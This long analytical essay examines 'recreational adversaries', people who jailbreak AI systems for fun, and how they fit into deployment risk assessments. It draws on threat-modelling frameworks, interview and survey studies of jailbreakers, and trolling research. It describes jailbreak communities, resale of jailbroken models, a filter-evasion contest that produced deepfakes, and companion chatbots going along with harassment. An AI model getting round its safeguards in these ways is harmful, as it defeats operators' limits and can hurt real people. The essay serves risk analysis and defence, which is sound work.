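# Recreational Adversaries in the Risk Assessment of Deployed AI

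## How risk assessments of deployed AI describe attackers

A recreational adversary is a person who tries to make an AI system do what its operator forbids, mainly for enjoyment, curiosity, status or relief from boredom. People who assess the risks of AI have mostly considered attackers who want to do serious harm and hope the system will help them. Whether this difference matters depends on what the assessments are for and how they describe attackers.

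An AI company deploys a model when it lets people outside the company use it, through a chat website, a programming interface or a downloadable file. In a deployment risk assessment, the company or a government tries to work out what harm could follow and how likely it is. The general method comes from computer security. *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), a manual from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk in terms of the damage an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. NIST also warns that such assessments are often imprecise and rely on the assessor's judgement. Some harms from AI need no attacker, as when a model mistakenly gives bad medical advice, but misuse does, so assessing it partly involves assessing the people who might attempt it.

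### Safeguards and the effort of getting past them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces. They also monitor accounts and ban some of them. Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa (2002) used the word more broadly in *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems*, for anything that reduces risk, which would include door locks and backups.

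A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give what its safeguards should withhold. It may work for one question and fail on the next. Assessors worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most forbidden requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. Someone trying to build a weapon would probably need answers to many questions over weeks or months, and with one-off jailbreaks they would have to start again each time. A universal jailbreak would work for most of those questions until the developer noticed, and the person building the weapon could use one that somebody else had found.

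To find such weaknesses before others do, developers engage a red team, a group that attacks a system so that its makers can measure and fix its flaws. A red team mainly measures the effort an attack takes. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives a worked example. A hypothetical developer attacks its safeguards component by component and estimates how much work a malicious person would need to evade them. The developer then combines the results to estimate how much the safeguards as a whole would slow that person down.

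Suppose an assessment estimates that bypassing a system's safeguards takes forty hours. How much protection that provides depends on the attacker. It is a strong barrier to someone who gives up after one evening, but someone who enjoys the work would willingly spend forty hours on it over a month.

Developers can put measurements like this into a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, borrow the practice from industries such as nuclear energy, aviation and railways. The relevant risk is usually uplift, the increase in risk from making the AI system available. A chatbot gives no uplift to someone who could have done the same damage using library books, even if the conversation looks alarming. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for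 safeguards against misuse*, show how a developer could use a red team's estimate of effort in a numerical model of uplift. This calculation still needs a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources.

### Intent, skill, resources and access

Computer security specialists had to work out how to describe attackers decades before AI companies did. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Who Is the Opponent?* starts from the point that defenders first have to know who their enemies are. Assessors usually describe attackers along a few dimensions. Intent is what the attacker wants to bring about. Skill ranges from copying other people's methods to inventing new ones. Resources include money, time and colleagues. Access is whether the attacker starts inside or outside the organisation.

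NIST first sorts adversaries by type, such as a lone outsider, an insider, an ad hoc group, a competitor or a nation-state. It then has assessors rate each one from very low to very high on capability, intent and targeting. Capability combines expertise with resources, and targeting is how deliberately the adversary selects a victim.

The intent scale poorly describes people who attack for amusement. They fit best at its lowest level, which describes an adversary who wants to usurp, disrupt or deface an organisation's systems and does not worry about detection. The scale ranges from defacement to the destruction of an organisation's core mission, so it tracks how much damage adversaries want to do and how carefully they hide. A person who works for weeks to get forbidden text out of a chatbot, and then posts a screenshot, may not want to do any damage. That person would score near zero on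 intent but quite high on capability, and the ratings would not explain their motive.

NIST's older guide, by Stoneburner and colleagues, is more useful for describing a jailbreaker than the 2012 edition that replaced it, because it lists likely motives beside each kind of human threat. For hackers it gives challenge, ego and rebellion, and for insiders it includes curiosity and ego alongside money and revenge. The tables of threat sources in the 2012 edition have no column for motive.

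Casey (2007), in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, describes 22 threat agent archetypes that security staff at the chipmaker Intel drew up for the company's risk managers. The archetypes are distinguished by eight attributes: intent, access, outcome, limits (how far the agent will break the law), resources, skill, objective and visibility. The staff thought the word "hacker" was too vague to plan with, because people applied it to almost anyone who broke into a computer, so they split it into narrower categories.

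One of the resulting characters, the Cyber Vandal, gets thrills from intrusion or destruction and has no strong agenda. Another, the Sensationalist, will use any method to become notorious. Casey even has a resource level called "contest", for short-lived and perhaps anonymous groups that dissolve once they reach a single goal, and the example he gives is thrill-seekers racing to break into a target. Members of such a contest have enough skill, by the library's definitions, to create new attacks within a narrow field. Of the schemes compared here, Intel's has the clearest place for a person who attacks for fun. (It is not alone in having one. A security handbook from Google includes hobbyists among its attacker profiles, and describes the first hackers as curious people who wanted to understand how systems worked.)

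Intel's eight attributes did not include motive. Casey (2015), in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, explains that the team left it out deliberately because it thought attacks for fame and attacks for money called for the same defences. The team changed its mind after finding in practice that motive helps to predict which targets attackers will choose, and how hard and for how long they will push. Casey writes that a spy who acts from ideology may work quietly for years, whereas a vandal "out for kicks" attacks intensely and soon loses interest.

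The revised library has ten motives, including notoriety and "personal satisfaction", which covers curiosity and thrill-seeking. Oddly, it lists dominance over others as the Cyber Vandal's main motive and personal satisfaction as the second. Experienced staff reached these judgements after months of working sessions. Casey offers no data on how long vandals keep going, so an assessor who expects them to lose interest is relying on an assumption.

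*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, drops attackers' motives from the assessment. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of "operational capacity", which combine funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one scale. The scale runs from amateur hackers to nation-state operations, according to a summary of Nevo's *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*. The experts judged how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights was at each level. RAND still uses five levels of capacity, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies to the theft of research ideas.

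RAND's scale ranks attackers by their means, regardless of their reasons, so a bored teenager belongs near the bottom and a skilled group playing for prestige belongs higher up. The middle level includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. This makes sense for theft, because a defense has to withstand the same attack whoever carries it out. But the report explicitly excludes misuse through the public interface. People who attack a deployed chatbot this way don't have to break in, because they already have an account, often a free one, and they can try again with almost no effort.

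A second gap concerns the number of attempts, which can be large because retrying takes little effort. RAND scores the chance that a single operation succeeds, and notes that many attempts would raise the chance that at least one does. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, a thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. The formula is only a rough guide, because people copy each other and so real attempts are not independent. But it shows why many weak attackers can matter together, even when an assessor has correctly rated each one as weak. NIST similarly lets an assessor treat many small occurrences as one larger event when assessing harm.

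### The novice who wants mass harm

Developers of AI with dangerous capabilities usually centre their risk assessments on one type of attacker, rather than working through a list of 22. This attacker has little training and wants to cause mass harm, perhaps with a pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, but lacks the knowledge to do it. The cyberattack template from Goemans and colleagues is an example. Each of its risk models has a threat actor, a route to harm and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The system would provide uplift if it let this person perform like a cybersecurity apprentice, who is one tier higher.

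Assessors start with the non-expert attacker because this is the easiest case. They argue that if a system cannot help with the least sophisticated attack that would still do serious damage, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. An evaluator can then test the model on tasks that approximate the skills such an attacker would need, and a poor score supports the claim that the risk is acceptable. Another reason to focus on non-experts is that experts are few and can already do much of the damage themselves, whereas a system that turned beginners into experts would greatly increase the number of capable people. Assessors assume malicious intent because no test can show how many people want to cause a catastrophe, and it is more cautious to suppose that somebody does.

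The novice is a reasonable starting point for assessing what a model is *capable* of, but an expert might benefit from a hint that a beginner could not use. A model that fails to help beginners could therefore still be dangerous when an expert uses it.

Goemans and colleagues wrote an "inability argument", which holds that a system could not do the harm even without safeguards. In hacking, that argument has become much harder to make. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that an earlier RAND study found no statistically significant uplift from AI assistance, but conclude that by April 2026 AI had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A developer who can no longer argue inability has to argue that the safeguards will hold. The attacker in the threat model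 then has to get past those safeguards and turn what the model provides into actual harm.

In the usual threat model, the same malicious novice finds the jailbreak and builds the weapon, and the red team estimates how much effort that person would need. This may be badly wrong about who finds the jailbreak. AISI expects that after a system's release, new methods of evading safeguards will appear and more people will try to evade them. That forecast doesn't depend on the newcomers wanting a catastrophe, and many could be doing it for fun.

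An assessor who doesn't distinguish people who jailbreak a system for fun from people who want the harmful result could err in either direction. Treating every attempted jailbreak as serious misuse would exaggerate the danger, perhaps enormously. Dismissing recreational adversaries as harmless would overlook the hours of work they save attackers and the methods they publish, which anyone can use. The size of either error depends on how many such people there are, how long they persist, how fast they learn and whether their discoveries reach anyone who means harm. If most people who test a system's safeguards don't want to hurt anybody, a threat model built around the malicious novice could miss how recreational adversaries affect the risk.

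## What counts as a recreational adversary

Someone counts as a recreational adversary if they are trying to defeat the operator's limits and the reward lies mainly in the attempt or in the audience for it. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student in 2023, met both conditions. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that Albert wrote jailbreaks, ran a website where visitors voted on them, and compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a game. Albert's requests ranged from weapons instructions to an imitation of Ernest Hemingway, so the answers themselves were probably not the main attraction.

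Someone who makes strange requests within the rules isn't an adversary, because they aren't getting around any limit. People who attack by invitation aren't adversaries either. *Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes an arcade machine on which players try to talk chatbots into swearing or giving away a car. The players may enjoy themselves as much as Albert did, but they are doing what the machine's makers asked.

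Other people break the same rules for different rewards. Criminals want money. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes a subscription service, advertised to cybercriminals, that resold jailbroken access to the chatbot Grok in 2026. Activists want to change what a company or government does, and customers annoyed by a refusal just want the answer. A serious misuser wants the harmful result, and would copy the same weapons instructions from a library if they were there. A recreational adversary would lose interest in them because there would be no puzzle left to solve.

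Paid red teamers may use the same methods as hobbyists and enjoy the work as much, but they have permission and a wage. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a 2025 paper on red teamers' mental health, treats red teaming as a form of labour, often with insecure employment. Bounty hunters are between these two groups. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses and gives them permission within its rules, but some of them would presumably attack the system without one.

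"Recreational adversary" is not an established term, and people who attack chatbots for fun don't agree on a name for what they do. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, asked 28 people what they called it. Six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming" and two said "jailbreaking", while others offered "alchemy", "scrying" and "spellcasting". The researchers settled on "red teaming" for all of it, paid or not. That usage is too broad for a risk assessment, which has to separate attackers the developer engaged from attackers it didn't.

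### The interviews of 2022 and 2023

The closest study of these people is by Inie and colleagues. They conducted the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when strangers were posting screenshots of its failures across social media. The researchers approached the people who were most active in those discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). The video calls lasted nearly an hour on average, and the researchers asked participants to demonstrate an attack if they were willing.

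The participants included research scientists, students, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They labelled more than 2,000 passages and stopped recruiting at 28 people because further interviews were adding little to the categories.

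They gave the activity five traits:

- It seeks out limits: participants wanted the model to do something its creators did not want.
- It is non-malicious.
- It is manual, in that people write the prompts themselves instead of running an automated attack.
- It is a team effort, even among people who belong to no team. Participants borrowed each other's ideas and were careful about giving credit.
- It takes an "alchemist mindset", a willingness to mix things together without knowing why the result works.

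Most participants attacked models in their own time, mainly because they found it interesting or enjoyable. One asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described falling into a sort of trance of trial and error and spending an hour or two on something they had not meant to start. Hobbyists often wanted to make the model obey, while the professionals looked for ways it could fail.

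Many participants also mentioned recognition from others as a motive. One had posted a comic rewrite of a pop song by ChatGPT, and about 100,000 people saw the post. A former improvisational comedian said that publishing the results and talking to people who responded was part of the play. Others had professional reasons, such as hoping to be hired.

Concern about harm was a third intrinsic motive in the study, alongside curiosity and fun. One participant wanted the public to stop believing that OpenAI's chief executive had powerful AI under control. If that was the main reason for the attacks, this person was closer to an activist than to a recreational adversary. The sample therefore doesn't match the definition used here, because it includes hobbyists, professionals and people with a cause, and many participants had several motives.

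Most non-professional participants estimated that they spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. These figures come from a period when attacks nearly always worked. One professional red teamer in the study could not recall their team ever failing. A hobby that brings success within an afternoon may well attract different people from one that involves weeks of failure, so the estimates could be a poor guide to hobbyists who attack better-defended systems.

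### How far to trust the finding of non-malice

Inie and colleagues report that their 28 participants said they were not interested in doing harm or breaking the law. This is fairly believable for those participants, but it is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general, mostly because of how people came to be in the study.

Someone who jailbroke models quietly, for fraud or harassment, would not have been posting in the forums where the researchers looked, and anyone who did post still had to agree to a recorded interview with academics. The acknowledgements list 26 participants by name or pseudonym, which suggests that nearly everyone in the sample was comfortable being publicly associated with the activity. Inie and colleagues concede that participants would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. One interviewee talked about subjugating the AI agents and later asked the researchers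 not to attach a name to the remark. It was probably a joke, but it shows that participants were thinking about how they would look.

The finding is also partly true by definition. The researchers say they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks and would not count a practice kept secret as red teaming. Malicious jailbreakers who told nobody would fall outside the category, however many there were.

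Even a random sample of 28 would have been too small to rule out a malicious minority. If one jailbreaker in twenty were malicious, such a sample would include none of them almost a quarter of the time (0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24). Inie and colleagues say plainly that a grounded theory is not meant for statistical prediction. Their interviews show that some people attack AI systems for enjoyment and describe what that enjoyment is like, but they can't show what proportion of attackers are harmless.

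Participants meant no harm, but they did not always agree with developers about what was harmful. One thought it didn't matter if an AI said racist things, because people would be racist or not regardless. Several worried more about automated hacking and misinformation than about the offensive outputs that had made the news. A person without malice can still publish a method that the developer considers dangerous because they think the developer is wrong.

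### What newer studies add

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed people whom the interviews could not reach. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, they screened 3,270 British adults in the summer of 2024 and analysed anonymous answers from 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 231 (about a quarter) said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had intentionally refused. When asked why, 121 chose entertainment, 129 chose exploring the system's capabilities and boundaries, and 120 wanted specific information. Respondents could give more than one reason, and some gave all three.

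Few of these people can have belonged to the small online scene that Inie and colleagues studied, whose active core one participant estimated at a dozen people on Twitter. Ordinary users evidently break chatbots' rules for amusement too. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" might describe most of this behavior better than "jailbreaking".

But the survey can't separate recreational adversaries cleanly from other users. It counted anyone who had tried to get past a refusal, including annoyed customers such as a book author whose chatbot would not describe a gory scene and a person who was sure the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. The questionnaire also focused on three motives, none of which was money, status or a wish to hurt someone. Respondents could write in other reasons, but hardly anyone did, and people rarely volunteer that they meant harm. So the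 survey doesn't confirm that respondents meant no harm. It does show that wanting to play and wanting the answer are about equally common, and that the same person often has both motives.

More recent interview research has focused on professionals and academics. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with red teamers in companies and universities, and its topics include how their organisations protect their mental health. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, including students, about how they create and reuse collections of test prompts. This work helps explain how developers test their systems, but an employee working through a list of harms is a poor model for an amateur who can stop when bored. The best account of amateurs' motives is still one from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release.

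### Hard cases

Many difficulties with the definition disappear if it applies to attempts instead of people. A hobbyist whom a developer hires as a red teamer is not a recreational adversary at work, because the developer has asked for the attacks, but is one again when they go home and break a rival company's chatbot for fun. Attempts made before the job offer are harder to classify. One of Inie's participants gave what they called a banal reason for the hobby: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Someone who would stop as soon as the job prospects disappeared is looking for work rather than recreation, but most people who hope to be hired probably couldn't say whether they would stop.

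The definition usually shouldn't include a journalist who breaks a chatbot for a story, even though journalists also have an audience. A reporter usually wants to show something about the company, such as that its safety claims are false, and a leaked memo would serve as well as a jailbreak. A hobbyist who posts a jailbreak wants to impress other hobbyists with the jailbreak itself. Bloggers can have either motive or both. The difference may be small for a risk assessment, because reporters and hobbyists both publish what they find.

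Someone who starts for fun and then sells access stops being a recreational adversary when money becomes the main reason to continue. This change is hard to see from outside because the person may keep using the same methods and accounts. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a commercial case, in which a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim built a hacking product on jailbroken versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Sellers like Trim did not necessarily begin as hobbyists.

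An attacker can also be motivated by both fun and profit. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that, according to Tokyo police, a high school student used a program made with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million sets of customer records from an internet café chain. The student told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun. Digital Watch's *Japanese high-schooler suspected of hacking net-cafe chain using AI* adds that police had already arrested the same teenager in a separate case involving credit card misuse. The student may not count as a recreational adversary in the sense used here, because the limits the student defeated were those of the café's servers. Unless the student also had to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, the AI was a tool in the attack and not its target.

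The hardest case is abuse committed as a joke. In early 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on social media. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to the message board 4chan, where users had been competing to get past the filters on image generators. The competitions ran daily for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). The users were trying to defeat the operators' limits and were competing in front of an audience, but they also produced degrading pictures of a real woman.

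Nothing in the definition requires a recreational adversary to be harmless, so the damage does not exclude them. What matters is whether they would have accepted a substitute. A player who would have been just as happy to beat the filter with a picture of a forbidden teapot was there for the contest. If the humiliation of a particular woman was what made it funny, the harmful result was the point, and that player was a serious misuser who happened to be laughing. The same thread could easily have held both. (Research on trolling, the subject of a later section, deals with people for whom the victim's distress is part of the enjoyment.)

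### Whether motive belongs in a risk model

Given these cases, an assessor could reasonably leave motive out. The 4chan competitions show how hard motive is to observe. Reporting on the same Graphika study, CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* described a "game" of sorts, while Bloomberg said the ultimate goal was to create sexual images of prominent women. Both may be accurate. A developer reading its own logs has even less evidence of motive, since a novelist, a bored student and a poisoner might all type the same request. Asking users why they made a request doesn't settle their motive, for the same reasons that the interviews are weak evidence of non-malice.

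The other objection is that harm does not depend on motive. A jailbreak published as a joke works just as well for someone who wants to use it. Inie and colleagues mention the worm that brought down the early internet in 1988, which its author reportedly released only "to see if it could be done". One of their participants judged attacks by their consequences, saying that a rude answer nobody else sees hardly matters but tricking a public bot into insulting other people does. On this view, an assessor should ask what attackers do and who gets hurt, not why they do it.

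The argument for including motive is that it predicts what attackers will do. One example is how persistent they will be, which is partly why Casey's team at Intel came round to recording motive. Another is whether they will publish their methods, since someone who wants admiration has to show somebody the jailbreak, whereas someone who sells access has reason to keep it secret. A public post raises risk by giving strangers the method, but also lowers it by letting the developer fix the weakness. Inie and colleagues say that many of the techniques they recorded had stopped working by the time their paper was published, partly because the community was so open.

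Motive should also affect how people respond to incentives. In 2023 OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push its models' limits, but that it might suspend or ban those who repeatedly broke its rules. Greg Brockman, the company's president, was considering a bounty programme at the time. A bounty might attract someone who wants recognition or a challenge, but it offers little to someone who wants a weapon.

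Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bounty persuades half of the recognition-seekers who find jailbreaks to report them privately, and none of the sellers. If recognition-seekers make up 80% of the finders, the developer hears from 40% of all finders. If they make up 20%, it hears from only 10%. An assessor who knew only how many jailbreaks people had found could not tell which percentage to expect.

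The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If motive affects harm only through behaviour, such as how long people try, whether they publish and what they do with the output, an assessor who has measured the behaviour gains nothing by adding the motive. But nobody has measured how attackers will behave towards a system that is not yet public, or under a bounty that does not yet exist. The assessor then has to guess, and the guess will probably be better if it distinguishes an amateur showing off from a criminal with customers.

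The quantities in the risk model should be behaviours, such as hours spent, attempts made and methods published. Motive can help estimate these quantities, but with wide uncertainty, because the evidence linking motives to behaviour is largely expert judgement and a few dozen interviews. Once a method is public, the adversary's motive is a poor reason to lower an estimate of harm, because other people then have the method and their motives matter too.

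## Personality and situation as causes of attacks for fun

Psychologists began studying people who misbehave online for amusement, mostly under the name of trolling, long before anyone interviewed jailbreakers. A troll provokes other people online or disrupts their conversations with nothing obvious to gain. Some researchers attribute trolling to personality. If they are right, a small and fairly stable group does most of it, and an assessor could apply one estimate of that group's share of users to different AI systems. Others attribute it to mood and surroundings, in which case many ordinary people might join in on a bad or boring day and the share would rise and fall.

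### The taste for trolling

The personality account draws heavily on *Trolls just want to have fun* (Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus, 2014), which reports two online studies with 1,215 respondents in total. They filled in questionnaires about four traits known as the Dark Tetrad: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness, short of a clinical diagnosis) and everyday sadism (enjoying other people's pain).

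In the first study, 418 Americans said what they most enjoyed doing on websites with comments. "Trolling other users" was the favourite of 5.6%, while 23.8% preferred debating and 41.3% never commented. The 5.6% comes from this study alone and represents about 23 people, or 28 to 29 if the sample was just over 500, as some of the paper's test statistics imply. The people who chose trolling scored higher than the others on all four traits. The figure is a weak estimate of how common trolls are, because the group is small and because it leaves out anyone who trolls now and then but prefers chatting.

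The second study surveyed 797 students and paid online respondents, and scored them on four statements about trolling, such as enjoying "griefing" (spoiling a game for other players). Sadism correlated with this score at 0.68, more strongly than any other trait, and remained the strongest predictor when the researchers held the other traits constant. Sadism had little relation to enjoying chat or debate, so the result doesn't simply reflect time spent online. Some of the correlation may come from overlapping questions. The sadism questionnaire included items on torturing characters in games and making jokes at others' expense, so a person who likes cruel jokes and rough games would score highly on both scales.

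In a follow-up with 1,715 respondents, *Internet Trolling and Everyday Sadism* (2018), Buckels, Trapnell and colleagues showed some respondents photographs of people suffering. Trolls and sadists took more pleasure in the photographs than the rest did and rated the victims' pain as milder. Others judged descriptions of harmful acts. Trolls excused the person responsible more readily if they found the act funny, according to Buckels' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

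Later studies mostly agree. *Relationship Between Online Trolling and Dark Tetrad Personality Traits* (Hidalgo-Fuentes, González-Pérez and Martínez-Álvarez, 2025) pooled 24 articles covering 14,044 people. Sadism again had the strongest correlation with trolling, at 0.49, followed by psychopathy at 0.43. A correlation of 0.49 means that sadism scores account for about a quarter of the variation in trolling scores. Results varied widely, and the researchers would expect a new study to find a correlation anywhere from 0.20 to 0.71. They also judged more than half of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

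The larger problem is that these studies mostly compare one set of a person's answers with another, and people who are willing to admit to cruelty may also be more willing to admit to trolling. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) checked questionnaires against nearly 57,000 Reddit comments by 114 participants. Dark traits predicted how uncivil people said they were but did not significantly predict how toxic their comments were. *Do Dark Humour Users Have Dark Tendencies?* measured people's ability to troll, which had a correlation of only 0.26 with sadism. A sample of 114 could easily miss a modest effect, so sadism probably matters, but less than a correlation of 0.49 suggests.

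Even a strong correlation between sadism and trolling would not show that trolls form a separate group. Sadism scores run along a continuum, as height does, and these studies give no cutoff that separates trolls from ordinary people.

### Bad moods and bad examples

In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether ordinary people could be led to troll. They paid 667 Americans to take a five-minute quiz and then join an online discussion. Some got easy questions (unscramble "PAPHY") and others got hard ones (unscramble "DEANYON"), and all of them saw their score next to a supposed average of eight out of fifteen. Participants averaged 11.2 correct answers on the easy quiz and 1.9 on the hard one. In a questionnaire, those who took the hard quiz reported feeling angrier, more tense and more tired than those who took the easy one.

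Participants then had to comment on an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton. The researchers had placed three comments at the top of the discussion, civil for some participants and insulting for others. Two experts, who did not know which version each participant had seen, decided which of the 791 new posts were trolling. They counted 35% as trolling when the quiz was easy and the comments were civil, just under half when either the quiz was hard or the comments were insulting, and 68% when both were the case. The hard quiz raised the odds of trolling by 89%, and the insulting comments by 68%.

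A rate of 35% looks high for people who had just done well in a quiz and read polite remarks, probably because the experts counted any post that was offensive, irrelevant or likely to anger people, whether or not its writer meant it that way. One of their examples is a remark that Ted Cruz had a very good chance of becoming president. Buckels and colleagues were looking for people who like trolling, whereas Cheng and colleagues were counting bad comments. They could both be right if people who would never call themselves trolls write many of the bad comments. The experiment shows that many people will post something worse when conditions are worse, but not that they would take up trolling as a hobby.

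Cheng and colleagues also examined 16.5 million posts on the news site CNN.com, using other readers' complaints as a sign of trolling. People with no earlier complaints against them wrote 26% of the flagged posts, and people who already had a record wrote the other 74%. The preceding posts in a discussion predicted whether a post would be flagged better than the writer's identity did, scoring 0.74 against 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A newcomer's post had a 2% chance of being flagged if readers had flagged none of the first four posts in an exchange, and a 49% chance if they had flagged all four.

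Those figures probably overstate how much people follow others' example, since some topics anger everybody who reads about them. Cheng and colleagues removed banned users before most of this analysis because many were obvious trolls. Banned users were only about 2% of the total, but the personality account is about them.

For attacks on AI, mood matters less than seeing other people misbehave. The quiz made people irritable, and an irritable person who wants to get past a refusal is closer to an annoyed customer than to a recreational adversary. Bad experiences also don't always make people want to troll. *Troll story* (Volkmer, Gaube and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the link between trolling and dark traits in 1,026 German speakers, but found that leaving some of them out of an online ball game generally did not make them keener to troll. Seeing others misbehave can affect even someone in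 a good mood. A person who sees a funny jailbreak on social media learns that such things are possible and that others will applaud.

### Boredom

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed described motives closer to boredom than to anger. *On the Relation of Boredom and Sadistic Aggression* (Pfattheicher, Lazarević and colleagues, 2020) reports nine studies. In the early ones, which are surveys, people who were easily bored also reported more sadism, including online trolling. The later ones are experiments, with 4,097 participants, in which the researchers made people bored.

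*People behave more sadistically when they're bored* (Young, 2022) describes an experiment in which 129 people each sat in a cubicle with a modified coffee grinder and three maggots, each in a cup with a name on it. Some watched a 20-minute film of a waterfall, chosen for its dullness, and the others watched a documentary about the Alps. The researchers told them that they could shred the maggots if they wished, though the grinder did not actually harm the maggots. Thirteen people did so, twelve of them from the waterfall group. Most of the bored people left the maggots alone, but if the groups were about equal in size, nearly a fifth of the bored people chose to shred maggots, compared with almost none of the others.

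In other experiments, participants could change a stranger's pay while watching either a dull or an interesting video. When they could raise or cut the pay, boredom led to more cuts only among people who scored high on sadism. When they could only cut it, bored people made more cuts regardless of their score. Personality therefore changed the effect of boredom only when people had an alternative to cutting pay.

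The experiment with two options is the better guide here, because a bored person at a computer has many other things to do. It suggests that boredom mostly affects people who already have a taste for cruelty. But attacks on AI may appeal to a different taste. Pfattheicher and colleagues traced the effect of boredom to a search for novelty and excitement, and a jailbreak can offer both without hurting anyone. Boredom might therefore draw a wider group of people to jailbreaking than to cruelty. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments measured harm to strangers and maggots, not rule-breaking for its own sake.

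### When the target is a chatbot

A troll wants to upset somebody, and it is far from clear that a chatbot can be upset. But the victim may be somebody else. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) describes how 4chan users worked together to make Zo, a Microsoft chatbot of the late 2010s, say offensive things. If they succeeded, they would embarrass Microsoft and might upset the people who read the results.

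People also abuse chatbots when nobody else is there. *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008) studied conversations between the public and Jabberwacky, a chatbot made for entertainment. About 10% of the word stems were abusive, and about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex. Users also kept testing what the program could do, which sounds more like jailbreakers' curiosity than cruelty. *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* (De Angeli, 2009) reproduces an exchange in which the user kept making obscene remarks even after Jabberwacky asked whether the user liked cake. De Angeli thought the user was treating it as a toy. Evidently some people will abuse a chatbot even if it shows no distress and its answers are irrelevant.

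Newer systems give abusers more opportunity to continue. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that users start most of the harmful exchanges with companion chatbots, and that the chatbots play along with about 45% of harassment and 60–70% of sexual or violent messages. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 384 test conversations in which the abuse escalated, and general assistants ended only 62 (16%) outright.

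There is some evidence that abuse of machines reflects character. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* compared 40 Twitter users who had written to one of two well-known robots, some abusively and some not. Those who had abused the robot were also more abusive in their other tweets. The sample was small, and because tweets have human readers, the result may not apply to people who type insults in private.

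Abuse and jailbreaking also differ. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for both in 777,453 English conversations from 2023, on a website where people try out and compare AI models. After correcting for false alarms, they estimate that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant and 0.35% were jailbreak attempts. Insults and threats became more common as a conversation went on, whereas jailbreaks were concentrated in the opening message. Insults were also more likely after the assistant had apologised, plausibly because apologies follow mistakes. Alfred Benedikt Brendel of TU Dresden (2024) has pointed out that wrong or confusing answers can provoke users. People who open with a jailbreak planned it before the conversation began, so frustration during the conversation can't be the usual cause of jailbreaks.

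A plan to jailbreak a model could come from a lasting taste for jailbreaking or from a post the person saw that morning. Zeng and colleagues' software flagged 6,403 messages as jailbreaks, but these contained only 2,199 distinct texts, and one well-known template accounted for 191 of the messages, so a good deal of the jailbreaking was evidently copying. But the researchers counted messages and conversations, not people, so the 191 might be one enthusiast trying the template on every model or 191 newcomers trying it once. The pattern should be closer to the single enthusiast if personality is the cause, and closer to the 191 newcomers if people are following examples.

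Zeng and colleagues' comparison of models is harder to square with a fixed share. The proportion of conversations containing messages that an automated filter classed as harassment or hate varied thirteenfold between models, from 0.54% to 7.21%. Most of these messages were requests for toxic content, not insults to the assistant. The differences were widest in the opening message, before the model had replied. Either different models attracted different people, or people adjusted their requests to the model they were using, and the data can't separate the two. But an assessor who had measured the share on one model and applied it to another could have been wrong by a factor of ten. (The website's visitors came to test models, so none of these percentages describes ordinary users.)

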